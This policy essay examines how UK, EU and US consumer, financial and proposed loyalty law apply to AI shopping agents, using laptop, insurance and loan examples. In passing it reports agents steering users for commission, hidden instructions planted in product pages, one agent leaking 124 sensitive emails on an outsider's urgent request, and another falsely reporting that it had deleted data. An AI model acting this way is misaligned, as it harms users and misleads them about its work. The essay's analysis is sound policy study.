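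Most of the CMA's examples concern a company's own dealings with its customers, such as an agent that handles refunds and fails to account for the shop's extended returns period. The example closest to a shopping agent is a comparison service that asks customers what they want and recommends the cheapest matching deals. It must disclose how much of the market it searched, how it ranks the results and any links it has with suppliers. The results must also match what the customer asked for.

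Under that standard, an agent that searched only shops that accept its maker's checkout would have to say so. A line in the terms and conditions probably wouldn't be enough, because the CMA wants important information to be prominent. In its statement on Muse, the CMA said a company's terms should match its advertising and shouldn't surprise customers about who is responsible when something goes wrong. A company that advertises a personal agent but calls it only a tool in the contract could therefore face action from the CMA as well as claims in court.

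Since April 2025, the CMA has not needed to go to court to fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide turnover or order it to compensate customers. These powers cover an AI agent's conduct in the same way as a person's, as HSF Kramer's *CMA focus on agentic AI and impact on consumers* (2026) explains. Meta's 2024 revenue was about $164 billion, so its maximum fine would be around $16 billion.

Fines so far have been far smaller. Cochrane (2026), in *Direct consumer enforcement*, reports 20 investigations since the powers began. Between April and October 2026 the CMA imposed fines of just over £11.8m and ordered just over £2.3m in redress. These are early figures, and the threat of a larger fine may have helped persuade Meta to change its terms.

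### Where general consumer law stops

The guidance adds no duty to find out whether a product suits the customer or whether she can afford it. Suppose the student asks for "a good laptop for coursework, under £1,500". The £1,400 machine matches her request, so if the agent describes it accurately and discloses the commission and the limits of its search, it has probably met the CMA's standard. If she had asked for the cheapest laptop that could run her course software, the £1,400 machine wouldn't match, and the agent probably wouldn't meet the standard. Because the agent is judged against what the customer asks for, someone who doesn't know what she needs gets the least protection.

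The CMA's worked example of a personal agent has the same gap. *Agentic AI and consumers* describes a hypothetical service that tracks a user's spending, negotiates offers, switches her suppliers and makes purchases within limits she sets. The suggested safeguards include disclosing incentives, asking for confirmation before high-risk actions and keeping audit logs. They don't include checking whether she can afford a purchase, even though the agent tracks her spending.

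Two parts of the 2024 Act could be interpreted more broadly. The Act requires traders to meet a standard of professional diligence, meaning the skill and care that honest traders in that field would use. People might reasonably expect a company that sells a shopping agent with access to their email to ask about their budget, though they wouldn't expect that of a kettle shop. The Act also bans aggressive selling, and one factor in judging it is whether the trader exploited a misfortune it knew about. An agent that had read a user's rent arrears letter and then pressed her to buy a new phone might break that rule.

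Both arguments are plausible, but a company can't plan around either until a court or the CMA accepts it. The CMA says steering that harms consumers' economic interests is likely to be unlawful. But it would still have to show that the practice was unfair in one of the ways the Act lists, and selling someone a better product than they need isn't one of them.

### The same advice from a bank and a chatbot

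Financial services have stricter rules, but only for companies inside the regulatory perimeter, meaning those whose activities need a financial regulator's permission. Since July 2023, the FCA's Consumer Duty has required these firms to act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers, which includes acting in good faith, avoiding foreseeable harm and helping customers pursue their financial goals. Their products must also offer fair value. The Duty is not a fiduciary duty, and it doesn't oblige a firm to find each customer the best product.

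Suppose a customer has £2,000 of credit card debt at 24% a year and £8,000 in savings. She asks her bank's AI agent what to do with the savings, and it suggests putting them all into shares. If shares return 6%, the £2,000 she could have used to clear the card earns £120 a year while the debt costs her £480, leaving her £360 a year worse off. The bank can see the card balance, so the harm is foreseeable. She could complain to the bank and then to the Financial Ombudsman Service.

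If a general chatbot gave her the same answer, she would probably have neither protection. Investment advice needs a licence when it concerns a particular investment, and "put it in shares" doesn't name one. The chatbot would be much closer to needing a licence if it told her to buy a specific fund. This is an odd place to draw the line, because investing before paying off the card costs her more than a slightly expensive fund would.

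The FCA asked one of its executive directors, Sheldon Mills, to review how AI could change consumer finance. In *AI and the future of retail financial services*, Mills (2026) warns that general-purpose tools could shape people's financial decisions without clear oversight. Consumer research for the review, which surveyed more than 5,000 people, found that around 26% trust tools such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini for financial advice, and that few realise the usual routes to compensation won't apply (FCA, *The Mills Review*, 2026).

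About half of British adults say they already use language models for financial guidance, and many of them may not fully trust the chatbot they consult. One in five told Mills's researchers that they were open to AI making decisions for them. Demand was strongest for debt advice, pensions and investments, where a mistake can take years to notice.

Mills describes five roles a person can have as AI takes on more of the work: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. A student who scans her face to pay through ChatGPT Wallet is an approver. Someone whose Alexa buys an item when its price falls is closer to an observer. The licensing rules depend on what a company does, not on how much the customer has delegated. An agent could buy a year's groceries without asking and need no financial licence for choosing them, while a chatbot that only recommends a named pension might need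 one.

The Mills Review makes seven recommendations, starting with securing and adapting the regulatory perimeter. Freshfields (2026) stresses that the review recommends neither AI-specific regulation nor wholesale reform. A lawyer quoted in International Adviser's *Industry welcomes proposed changes to regulatory perimeters in Mills Review* interprets it as a recommendation that the FCA consider an urgent review of the perimeter.

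Mills also wants the FCA to lay the foundations for what he calls agentic finance. Addleshaw Goddard explains that this involves proof of who the user is, a separate identity for the agent, and authority that the user can limit and withdraw. A lender could then check that an agent is acting for the student and may borrow up to £500 for her, but it would need other information to judge whether £500 is too much.

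The last recommendation is a publicly backed AI service to help people understand and manage their money. Such a service would have no reason to take commission. But Greg Davies of Oxford Risk, which sells investor-profiling software, told International Adviser that plausible-sounding chatbots won't close the advice gap and that firms will need "auditable suitability logic". He has a commercial interest in this view, but the tests in which models gave the same person very different portfolios support it.

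### A kettle, a travel policy and a loan

How much protection a user gets depends on what she asks the agent to find.

| Request | What the company can do without a financial licence | What needs a licence | Who checks that it fits her | Who checks that she can pay |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A kettle | Recommend and order one | Possibly, taking payment straight from her bank account | Nobody | Nobody |
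| Travel insurance | Explain what policies usually cover | Recommending or arranging a particular policy for payment | The licensed seller | Nobody |
| A loan | Explain types of credit, or pay with a card she already has | Introducing her to a lender | The broker, to a limited extent | The lender |

If a shop pays the maker of an AI agent and the agent recommends the shop's £90 kettle, the maker has to disclose the payment but doesn't have to mention a £25 kettle that boils water just as well. If the agent makes the payment directly from the user's bank account, the maker might need permission to operate as a payments firm. The Consumer Duty would then cover the payment service, but not the choice of kettle.

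Travel insurance is different because arranging a policy, or advising on one, is a regulated activity if a company does it for remuneration. Commission clearly counts, and a subscription might too, so an agent that takes nothing from insurers isn't automatically exempt. Price-comparison websites already hold licences, and an agent that, like them, asked questions, ranked policies and earned commission from insurers would be hard to distinguish from them. A company without its own licence could act as the appointed representative of a licensed firm, which would then take responsibility for the regulated business.

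Suppose the user has asthma and is going to Spain for a week. Policy A costs £12 and excludes existing illnesses, while policy B costs £31 and covers her asthma. Under the demands and needs test, a licensed seller couldn't properly offer her policy A as a match. But policy B would probably pass the test even for a traveller with no illnesses, since it covers everything he needs and more. The rule protects people better against too little cover than against paying for more than they need, which is also the problem in the laptop example.

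If the company introduces the user to a lender for a loan, it needs a credit broker's licence and takes on a broker's modest suitability duty. If the agent instead charges £1,400 to a credit card she already holds, the company needs no broking licence because it hasn't introduced her to a lender, although she may pay a higher interest rate than on the loan.

Carrying on a regulated activity without permission is a crime, and even a licensed firm may be unable to enforce a contract against a customer if it results from an unlicensed introducer's activity. The Court of Appeal applied this rule in 2021, when a man recovered money he had moved into a risky pension after an unlicensed company advised him. A lender that accepted borrowers from an unlicensed AI agent might likewise be unable to collect the debts. Lenders therefore have their own reason to check whether an agent's maker is licensed,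 and they may do so before the regulator does.

### The FCA's response since July

The FCA's chair, Ashley Alder, welcomed the review without promising new rules. He credited the existing approach, which relies on the Consumer Duty and on making senior managers personally accountable (International Adviser, *FCA publishes roadmap on how to prepare for next phase of AI-driven change*). In October the FCA said it would use AI to automate more of its own supervision (Law360, *FCA Plans 'Agentic' Shift To AI-Powered Supervision*). This resembles another of Mills's recommendations, but it will mostly help the FCA supervise firms it already regulates.

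The FCA then issued two publications with the CMA, the data protection regulator and the communications regulator, Ofcom. *Protecting people and businesses in an agentic economy* (2026), published by the DRCF, the forum through which the four cooperate, sets out how existing law applies to personal agents. The regulators followed it with a letter to ministers on 16 November. Loosemore (2026), in *Latest Agentic Score*, quotes their complaint in the letter that not all companies had approached them early or openly.

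The FCA published its expectations in *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026) on the day Muse arrived in Britain. Albu's *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services* (2026) lists activities that may need permission, including payment services, financial promotions, credit broking and financial advice. Some agents may need permission from launch, and others may come to need it as they change. Calling a business a technology provider does not change whether it needs permission, according to Stan's *UK finance watchdog warns AI agent builders they may need a licence* (2026).

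The FCA also acknowledged that personal context makes the legal questions harder. A website that tells all its readers about a fund is clearly publishing general information. If a chatbot that remembers a user's age, savings and pension names the same fund, the user could easily take it as personal advice, even if the wording is identical. As agents remember more, their ordinary answers could come to count as advice without anyone at the company deciding to offer it.

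The FCA expects AI providers to give clear disclaimers about the limits of a model's financial information and to back them with operational safeguards. The safeguards matter more, because a disclaimer leaves the advice on the screen, and in the experiments on shoppers, people told about a chatbot's bias still mostly followed its advice. A safeguard could stop the agent from naming any lender until its maker had a licence.

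Licensed firms have to prepare for customers who use an agent to act for them. Albu says firms should work out how to recognise an agent, what the customer has authorised it to do, and whether to accept payments it orders. On 30 November the FCA added examples of good and poor practice, and said agents need clear limits to protect consumers (O’Hanlon, 2026, *FCA says consumer control is vital for agentic AI*).

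The FCA has so far explained the limits of its regulation but hasn't changed them, and it can't do so alone because Parliament sets them. Such changes can take years. In February 2021 the government promised to regulate buy now, pay later lending, and the rules started in July 2026. The FCA plans an "Agentic Policy Sprint" with companies and policymakers, but has set no date. It has also said it will step in against unlicensed services where necessary. A single case about an agent that recommended loans would probably settle more questions than another FCA statement.

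### EU rules on ranking, insurance and redress

EU consumer law is similar to Britain's, which grew out of it. The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive bans misleading and aggressive selling but has no rules on suitability or affordability. It also requires companies that show search results to clearly disclose any payment made to rank a product higher. EU lawmakers explained that this can include a higher commission on each sale. An ordinary listing fee doesn't count unless it is meant to buy a better position.

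If Meta charged every seller the same percentage, it might therefore have nothing to disclose under this rule, even though it earned more from expensive goods. Meta would have to disclose it if a seller paid extra to come first. The rule is also written for lists that the customer sees. An agent that buys one laptop and shows her only the receipt has still ranked products, but nobody has tested whether its choice counts as search results.

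An EU customer has a better claim than a British one when a company hides its commission. Since 2022, EU countries have had to give people harmed by any unfair practice a remedy such as compensation or ending the contract. This covers misleading omissions, which Britain's planned rights of redress leave out. Maximum fines can be lower in the EU, though. In coordinated cross-border cases, countries must set the maximum at 4% or more of the company's turnover in the countries affected, while the CMA can fine up to 10% of worldwide turnover.

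The EU's Insurance Distribution Directive requires sellers to act in the customer's best interests and to offer only policies consistent with her demands and needs. It explicitly covers websites that rank or compare policies if the customer can buy through them, directly or indirectly. It exempts shops that sell small policies covering their own goods, although the insurer must still arrange for someone to consider the customer's needs. An AI company that recommended the same policy for a laptop sold by a shop wouldn't qualify for the exemption, so, as with buy now, pay later in Britain, it could face a stricter rule than the shop.

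Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has also banned AI systems that exploit a person's age, disability or social or economic situation in a way that seriously distorts their behaviour and causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. The ban might cover an agent that pushes an indebted user towards a ruinous loan, but it almost certainly wouldn't cover one that pushes an overpriced laptop.

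The planned Digital Fairness Act could go further. The European Commission concluded in 2024 that existing law didn't deal adequately with manipulative design and unfair personalisation, and estimated that such problems cost online consumers at least €7.9 billion a year. It consulted the public between July and October 2025 and scheduled a proposal for the last quarter of 2026. The European Parliament and national governments then have to agree on a text. The Digital Services Act, the EU's last big law on online platforms, took 22 months from proposal to signature and another 16 to apply in full. At that pace, a Digital Fairness Act proposed at the end of 2026 would bind shopping agents in early 2030.

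## US proposals for a duty of loyalty, and the objections

No US federal law specifically covers shopping agents. The closest Congress has come is the AI AGENT Act. Mark Warner, a Democratic senator from Virginia, published a draft on 29 June 2026 and introduced the bill on 21 July as its only sponsor, according to the U.S. Senate's *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (2026). The Senate sent it to the Commerce Committee, and it will lapse unless both houses pass it before this Congress ends in early January 2027.

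### Senator Warner's bill

Much of the bill concerns access to big websites. The June text, the Office of Senator Mark Warner's *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (2026), would let a user appoint a "custodial user agent", which is software she expressly authorises to deal with a large online platform for her, within limits and until she withdraws permission. Large platforms are those that have had more than 50 million US customers or subscribers in any month of the past year. They would have to let her agent do whatever she could do there herself. Amazon, which stops other companies' agents from buying on its site, would have to admit them.

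In return, the company offering the agent would have to register with the FTC. It could start by attesting to its own compliance. The FTC, or a private certifier it recognised, would then have 180 days to evaluate the registration. A certificate would create a presumption that the company was meeting its duties, which the FTC could rebut with evidence. The FTC couldn't recognise a certifier that got most of its revenue from a single agent company or platform, but it could recognise one funded equally by a dozen of them.

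The agent couldn't benefit itself "to the detriment of the user", cause her reasonably foreseeable harm, or go against her directions or reasonable expectations. It would have to act with the care of an ordinarily prudent person and keep real-time records of its actions that she could inspect. It could use her data only for the tasks she had delegated, and never for advertising.

The draft bans the agent from gaining at the user's expense, but it defines the agent as software, which doesn't earn commission. Read literally, the ban misses its main target, the company that does. A court would probably extend the ban to the company, because otherwise it would forbid almost nothing. The company must also take reasonable measures to keep its agents within the rules, and the FTC could hold it responsible for a pattern of violations. Adding "or its provider" to the ban would make clear that it covers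 the company.

Warner's draft is stricter than the law on investment advisers in one respect. An adviser can keep a conflict of interest if the client gives informed consent, but users couldn't waive the draft's duties by contract or consent. Disclosing a commission wouldn't excuse a recommendation that left the user worse off, though commission would remain legal when the recommendation did the user no harm. The draft expressly lets companies charge their users and doesn't mention fees from sellers.

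Users could complain to the FTC, but the draft gives them no express right to sue. The FTC would count each affected user as a separate violation when setting a fine, so at $100 per user, a company that steered a million people would owe $100 million.

It is unclear how far the bill would reach platforms' own assistants. Goodman (2026), in *Senator Warner Makes a First Foray into Agentic AI Regulation*, reads the draft as requiring Amazon to make Alexa serve the customer's interests. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) reads the introduced bill as written mainly for third-party agents, with the FTC setting special rules for the platforms' own agents. The bill might not cover an agent that bought only from small shops, because its definition depends on dealing with a large platform.

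Warner's publicity goes further than the June text. *Warner Rolls Out Comprehensive AI Legislative Agenda* (Office of Senator Mark Warner, 2026) promises that agents would have to act in users' best interests, and a one-page summary (Office of Senator Mark Warner, 2026) calls for "fiduciary-like" behaviour. The text contains neither phrase.

### Making companies fiduciaries

In *Designing Loyalty*, a Stanford policy brief from August, Genasci Smith, Wu and King (2026) propose a duty of loyalty that explicitly binds companies, both the developer, which trains the model, and the deployer, which offers the agent to users. They think a duty on the agent itself would be unenforceable because software is not a legal person and has no money to pay a judgment.

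They would require four things of these companies:

- Disclose any commercial relationship that could influence the agent, such as a referral fee.
- Don't steer users towards the company's own products or partners in ways that materially undermine their interests.
- Use the data that the agent collects only to carry out the user's instructions, unless she gives informed consent to something else.
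- Get her consent before high-stakes actions, including those in sensitive fields such as financial services.

The duty would apply only while the agent was using authority the user had delegated. OpenAI would owe a user loyalty when a Dot bought her a laptop, but not when ChatGPT explained a poem. Genasci Smith and colleagues borrow this limit from US workplace pension law, which makes people fiduciaries only to the extent that they perform certain functions.

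They would begin with finance and healthcare, where professionals already owe fiduciary duties. That order is sensible because mistakes in those fields do the most harm. But the student would probably get protection for a loan her agent arranged before she got it for a laptop the agent chose.

Owens and Law, of the campaign group Groundwork Collaborative, want the same standard for ordinary shopping. In *An Old Fix for a New Kind of Salesman* (2026), they point out that agency law has long governed people who act for others. An estate agent, for example, can't represent both a seller who wants the highest price and a buyer who wants the lowest. Owens and Law would require an AI agent to find the cheapest flight that met a traveller's criteria, regardless of what an airline had paid the agent's maker.

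Riedl and Desai (2025), in *AI Agents and the Law*, describe a user who wants an item for under $500. The agent buys it for $450, though it costs $425 elsewhere, because the agent's maker has a deal with the more expensive seller. The agent has followed the user's instruction, and she may never learn of the cheaper offer. A human legal agent who did this would breach the duty of loyalty. Riedl and Desai also describe an agent that picks the more expensive seller because its training favoured companies that oppose animal cruelty. A duty of loyalty could cover this case, which a ban on commission would not.

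Neither Owens and Law nor Genasci Smith and colleagues expect existing agency law to solve the problem alone. The Stanford authors doubt that courts would apply it to AI companies, because traditional agency requires the user to control the agent's actions directly. They conclude that Congress or a regulator would have to impose the duty.

Owens and Law's evidence of harm in live products is thin. They cite Walmart's chief executive, who told investors in April that shoppers who used its assistant, Sparky, spent about 35% more than those who didn't. That figure can't show that Sparky caused the extra spending, since people planning a big shop have more reason to ask for help.

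### Building loyalty in, or admitting that it is missing

Consumer Reports, the product-testing organisation, is working with Stanford's Digital Economy Lab on what they call loyalty by design. Under the early principles listed in Consumer Reports' *Reflections from the Conference Board AI Leadership Summit*, agents should disclose incentives, manage conflicts of interest, and let users take their preferences to another service, and evaluators should judge agents by measurable results for consumers. Consumer Reports also runs its own AI adviser, AskCR, which draws on its product tests and is free of commercial influence.

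Companies can adopt or ignore these design principles. The principles could still have legal effect, because the FTC can act against a company that advertises a loyal agent and doesn't supply one. But a company that depends on sales fees has the least reason to advertise a loyal agent.

Cheong, Hua and colleagues, in *AI Agents Are Not Ready to be Agents*, doubt that AI agents can meet the standards agency law sets for people. They consider four duties:

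- **Loyalty.** The company that trains the model, the company that deploys it and outsiders who plant text for it to read can all influence an agent. In one test they cite, an agent disclosed 124 emails containing sensitive data after somebody who wasn't its owner called the request urgent.
- **Disclosure.** A model's explanation is not a reliable record of how it made its choice. One agent assured a researcher that it had deleted some names that were still in its working context.
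- **Care.** Courts judge a human broker by what a reasonable broker would do, and no profession has established what a reasonable AI agent would do.
- **Obedience.** Agents miss some instructions that they should follow, and follow some that they should refuse.

Agency law also works by threatening people's money and reputations, and software has neither. Cheong and colleagues accept that the failures may change within a year as models improve.

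Most of these objections apply to making the software itself a fiduciary, which Genasci Smith and colleagues don't propose. A company, unlike software, has money and a reputation to lose. It would still be answering for an agent it can't fully control, but that is a problem more for a duty of care than for a duty of loyalty, since a company can always decline a commission even if it can't prevent its agent from ever misreading a product page.

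Cheong and colleagues want laws that divide duties among the companies involved, and logs that show when a company's rules overrode the user's goals. Until then, they want makers to tell users plainly that an AI agent is not a fiduciary. This notice would be honest, but it would also help the companies, since a user who had read it could hardly claim that she expected loyalty. The UK Supreme Court relied on that kind of expectation when it ruled on car dealers. Warner's bill bans waivers, which would stop a company from using such a notice to escape the bill's duties.

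The law professors Mark Bartholomew and Samuel Becher propose different remedies in *Consumer Protection Law Was Not Built for Robot Shoppers*, published in The Regulatory Review. Agents would carry a standard label, like the one on food, showing which sources they consult, whether they favour affiliated sellers and how they weigh recommendations. Independent auditors would check the label. Users could move their preferences and history to a rival service and switch off automation for purchases that matter to them personally, such as gifts. The rules would expire after a set period unless lawmakers renewed them.

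The audits are the most useful part, because most people in the e-book experiment didn't notice the steering, and a label that nobody verified would tell them little. Moving to a rival helps only users who have a reason to leave. The off switch deals with a harm that even a perfectly loyal agent could cause. Bartholomew and Becher worry that an agent trained on past purchases will keep buying what its user used to want.

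### One laptop under four rules

None of these proposals expressly requires a suitability or affordability check. Warner's draft comes closest, because a purchase that left a user unable to pay her rent could be a foreseeable harm if the agent had seen her bank balance, and a prudent person would probably ask about her balance. The FTC would have to write the detailed rules with the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau and two banking regulators, and could set special terms for agents in particular kinds of commerce. Those rules could include an affordability check.

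The fiduciary proposals from Genasci Smith and colleagues and from Owens and Law, and the Consumer Reports design principles, concern loyalty. The Stanford rule on consent to financial actions requires a company to ask whether the user agrees to a loan, but not whether she can repay it. Bartholomew and Becher rely mainly on disclosure and choice.

An example shows how much the kind of duty matters. Suppose a user has $1,000 and needs $400 of it for next week's rent. After that, her pay leaves her $80 to spare every two weeks. She asks an agent to recommend a laptop for coursework. The agent's owner earns nothing if she buys an adequate $650 model, but earns 5%, or $45, if she buys a $900 one. The shop offers both in four equal, interest-free instalments, due at checkout and two, four and six weeks later.

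| | $650 laptop | $900 laptop |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Paid in full, after next week's rent | $50 short | $300 short |
| In instalments, after the last payment | $190 left | $60 short |

The best result for her is the $650 laptop in instalments, so in this case borrowing helps.

| Rule | What it requires | Could she still get the $900 laptop? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Disclosure | The owner tells her about the $45 | Yes, however she pays |
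| Suitability | The owner asks about her needs and means, and recommends only what fits | Yes, if its questions don't bring out the rent |
| Loyalty | The owner disregards its $45 and recommends what serves her best | Only if it serves her better than the $650 one |
| Affordability | The lender checks her income, savings and essential spending | Yes, if she pays in full |

Disclosure helps her least. The agent could mention the $45 and keep praising the $900 laptop, and most shoppers in the e-book experiment followed a chatbot's advice under similar conditions.

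The result under a suitability duty depends on what the agent asks. If it asks only for her budget, she says $1,000, and the $900 laptop fits. If it also asks what else the money has to cover, it finds that she can't afford to pay for either laptop in full and can afford only the $650 one in instalments. But if her parents pay the rent, the $900 laptop suits her needs and means, so a basic suitability duty allows it even though the extra $250 buys nothing she needs.

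A duty of loyalty would still protect her in that case, but it wouldn't always require the agent to recommend the cheapest product. If the $900 laptop lasted five years and the $650 one lasted three, the first would cost $180 a year and the second about $217. A loyal agent could then recommend the $900 laptop to a user who could afford it. Under ordinary fiduciary rules, the agent's owner would need her informed consent to keep the $45. Under Warner's draft, the owner could probably keep it without her consent, because she would be no worse off.

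The affordability duty gives the strangest result, because it blocks only the payment option that leaves her less short. A lender under a rule like Britain's should refuse the $900 instalment plan, because she would be $60 short in six weeks. If she pays the $900 from her own account, she will be $300 short next week, but no lender is involved to check. The duty also doesn't affect the choice of laptop, so a richer user would pass the check and overpay by the same $250.

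### Vague standards and divided responsibility

Goodman's main objection is that a company can't be loyal to interests it can't identify. People weigh price, quality, status and ethics when they shop, and these often conflict. An agent may have to guess, and a plausible wrong guess can look much like favouring its owner's partners. If it recommends a $900 laptop over a less expensive one, it may have guessed that the user would want a better screen, or it may have been favouring a partner. Consumer Reports' *Takeaways from “The Race to Standardize Agentic Commerce” Webinar* concedes that nobody has yet formally defined or measured loyalty for AI agents.

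One answer is to measure how the commission changes recommendations, which doesn't require defining the perfect laptop. Suppose an agent recommends a $900 laptop to 60 of 100 similar users when it earns a commission on the sale. If it still recommends that laptop to 58 of them without the commission, its judgment may be poor, but the commission isn't the reason. If the number falls to 20, the commission is almost certainly the reason. The test can't detect a preference the agent acquired in training.

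More direct tests of loyalty are also being developed. In *Loyal Agent Evals*, Greenwood (2026) has published a method and a dataset for testing what he calls observable contractual loyalty.

Regulators also enforce loose standards elsewhere. The SEC declined to define "best interest" but has still brought cases under the rule. Affordability is the least vague of the four duties because much of it is arithmetic, although New Zealand's experience suggests that prescribing every step makes lenders too cautious.

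A second objection is that too many companies shape an agent's choice. The deployer's system prompt may favour one shop, the model's maker may have trained it to prefer well-known brands, and the shop may hide instructions for AI agents in its product page. The user can't see any of this. Cheong and colleagues warn that holding all of these companies liable would penalise those that had little control over the result.

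Lending rules offer a simpler approach. A British lender is responsible for its affordability check even if it pays another company to collect the documents. If the law likewise made the deployer answerable to the user, she would have one company to complain to, and that company could recover its losses from the others by contract. This seems better than binding developers and deployers equally, because the maker of a freely downloadable model can't see the system prompts that others write. Genasci Smith and colleagues partly address this problem by covering only agents under a company's control.

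A breach would still be hard to prove, because the companies hold the logs. Cheong and colleagues suggest shifting the burden of proof to defendants who control the evidence. A deployer that couldn't show why its agent chose the $900 laptop would then lose on that issue.

Warner's draft doesn't settle who bears the loss when an agent exceeds its authority, according to Davis Wright Tremaine. The firm's example is a user who asks for "a good hotel in New York" and gets a much more expensive room than she expected. The draft also treats a person who runs an agent for herself as a provider. She would have to register with the FTC before her software could shop for her through Amazon's interface, and the software would owe her the duties in the bill. Covering her this way looks like a drafting mistake that would be easy to fix.

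### Free services and private data

Davis Wright Tremaine expects the duties Warner proposes to strain services that depend on targeted advertising and to push companies towards subscriptions or flat fees. People who now use an agent for free might have to pay or stop using it. Among US brokers, the evidence is that stricter duties reduced the number of firms but improved the advice, and both effects could occur with AI agents.

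But the user in the example pays for the free service indirectly, because the owner earns $45 from a choice that costs her $250. If she paid the owner the $45 herself and bought the $650 laptop, she would be $205 better off. People seem to dislike a visible fee more than a larger hidden cost, so some would refuse to pay the fee and lose a service that had been useful to them.

A duty of loyalty also wouldn't have to end payments from sellers. If every shop paid the same flat fee, the agent could stay free and its owner would have no reason to prefer the $900 laptop, though the owner would still gain from a sale.

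The cost of registration, record-keeping and certification would be hardest on small companies. Warner's bill would also benefit them by letting a start-up's agent use Amazon on the same terms as the start-up's customers. A law that imposed the duties without granting this access would be harder on them.

Suitability and affordability duties also raise a privacy worry, because an agent can't judge whether a user can afford a purchase without knowing about her finances, such as when her rent is due. Genasci Smith and colleagues point out that an agent with wide access can infer financial distress, illness or immigration status from data it gathered for other tasks. Their proposal and Warner's both restrict what a company may do with such data. If a company used a user's bank records to check whether she could afford something she had simply ordered, it might break a loyalty law unless that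 law allowed the check.

Lawmakers could resolve this by allowing the check and forbidding any other use of the result. Some companies already collect the data. Owens and Law report that in May OpenAI announced a partnership with Plaid, which connects apps to bank accounts, to offer guidance based on people's income, debts and spending. For users who have connected their accounts, a duty would add little intrusion. If a user hasn't connected any, the agent could ask how much of the $1,000 she needs for other things, and she could decline to answer.

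### Users who want to choose badly

Some people will want the $900 laptop because it is beautiful, and they are entitled to buy it. The case for letting adults waste their own money is at least as strong for laptops as for bets, and a suitability duty could make a shopping agent paternalistic, nagging users about what they buy.

Warner's draft deals badly with a user who understands the risk and wants to buy anyway. Suppose she says, "I know about the rent, buy the $900 one anyway." If the agent obeys, it may cause her foreseeable harm, and she can't waive her protection against that harm. If it refuses, it has taken no action against her directions. Refusing is therefore safer for the company.

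The broker rules handle this better by attaching the duty to recommendations. A customer who insists on a share that her broker never suggested can generally have it. Similarly, a shopping agent could be required to recommend the $650 laptop and mention the rent once, then buy whichever laptop the user chose, even the $900 one. This wouldn't help a user who had let the agent buy without asking her, but in that case the agent would be choosing the laptop, so the full duty could apply to its choice.

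A company could abuse such an exception by coaxing users into asking for the expensive model by name. In Li's headphones experiment, an agent influenced the choice just by selecting which question to ask. Warner's draft would require records only of the actions an agent took for its user, but a regulator would also need a record of the conversation to tell a real request from one the agent had prompted.

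An affordability duty limits the customer's choice more, because the lender has to refuse, but it does so only when she wants to borrow.

### Whether existing law is enough

The FTC can already act against unfair or deceptive practices, and its endorsement guides require disclosure of hidden ties to sellers. Owens and Law, who want new duties, agree that existing law gives enforcers several tools. Riedl and Desai add that courts may look to agency law when judging AI companies, and that good industry practice might make rigid regulation unnecessary.

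This objection is strong if an agent's owner hid the $45, since the FTC probably wouldn't need a new law to act, but much weaker if the owner disclosed the payment. Genasci Smith and colleagues note that the FTC's AI cases in 2024 were about companies exaggerating what their products could do, not about whose interests the products served. The FTC's power over unfair practices might cover steering, but nobody yet knows whether it would use that power against an AI agent.

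Product liability wouldn't help her either. It covers defective or unsafe products, and an agent that sells her the $900 laptop isn't broken. ZwillGen, a US law firm, observes that a product can work exactly as its maker intended and still sacrifice the user's interest to profit.

Existing law covers more in Britain, where lenders must check affordability and an AI company that arranges loans or insurance may need a licence. A full affordability duty on the agent's owner there would largely duplicate the lender's check. A narrower rule could require the agent, with the user's permission, to give the lender relevant facts that the lender doesn't know.

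Warner's bill depends on the FTC for enforcement, and Goodman warns that the agency is now less independent because *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026) upheld the president's power to dismiss its commissioners. She is particularly worried about registration, since the FTC would decide which companies' agents could reach the big platforms. The draft overrides only state laws that are inconsistent with it, so states could still enforce their own consumer protection rules if the FTC did little.
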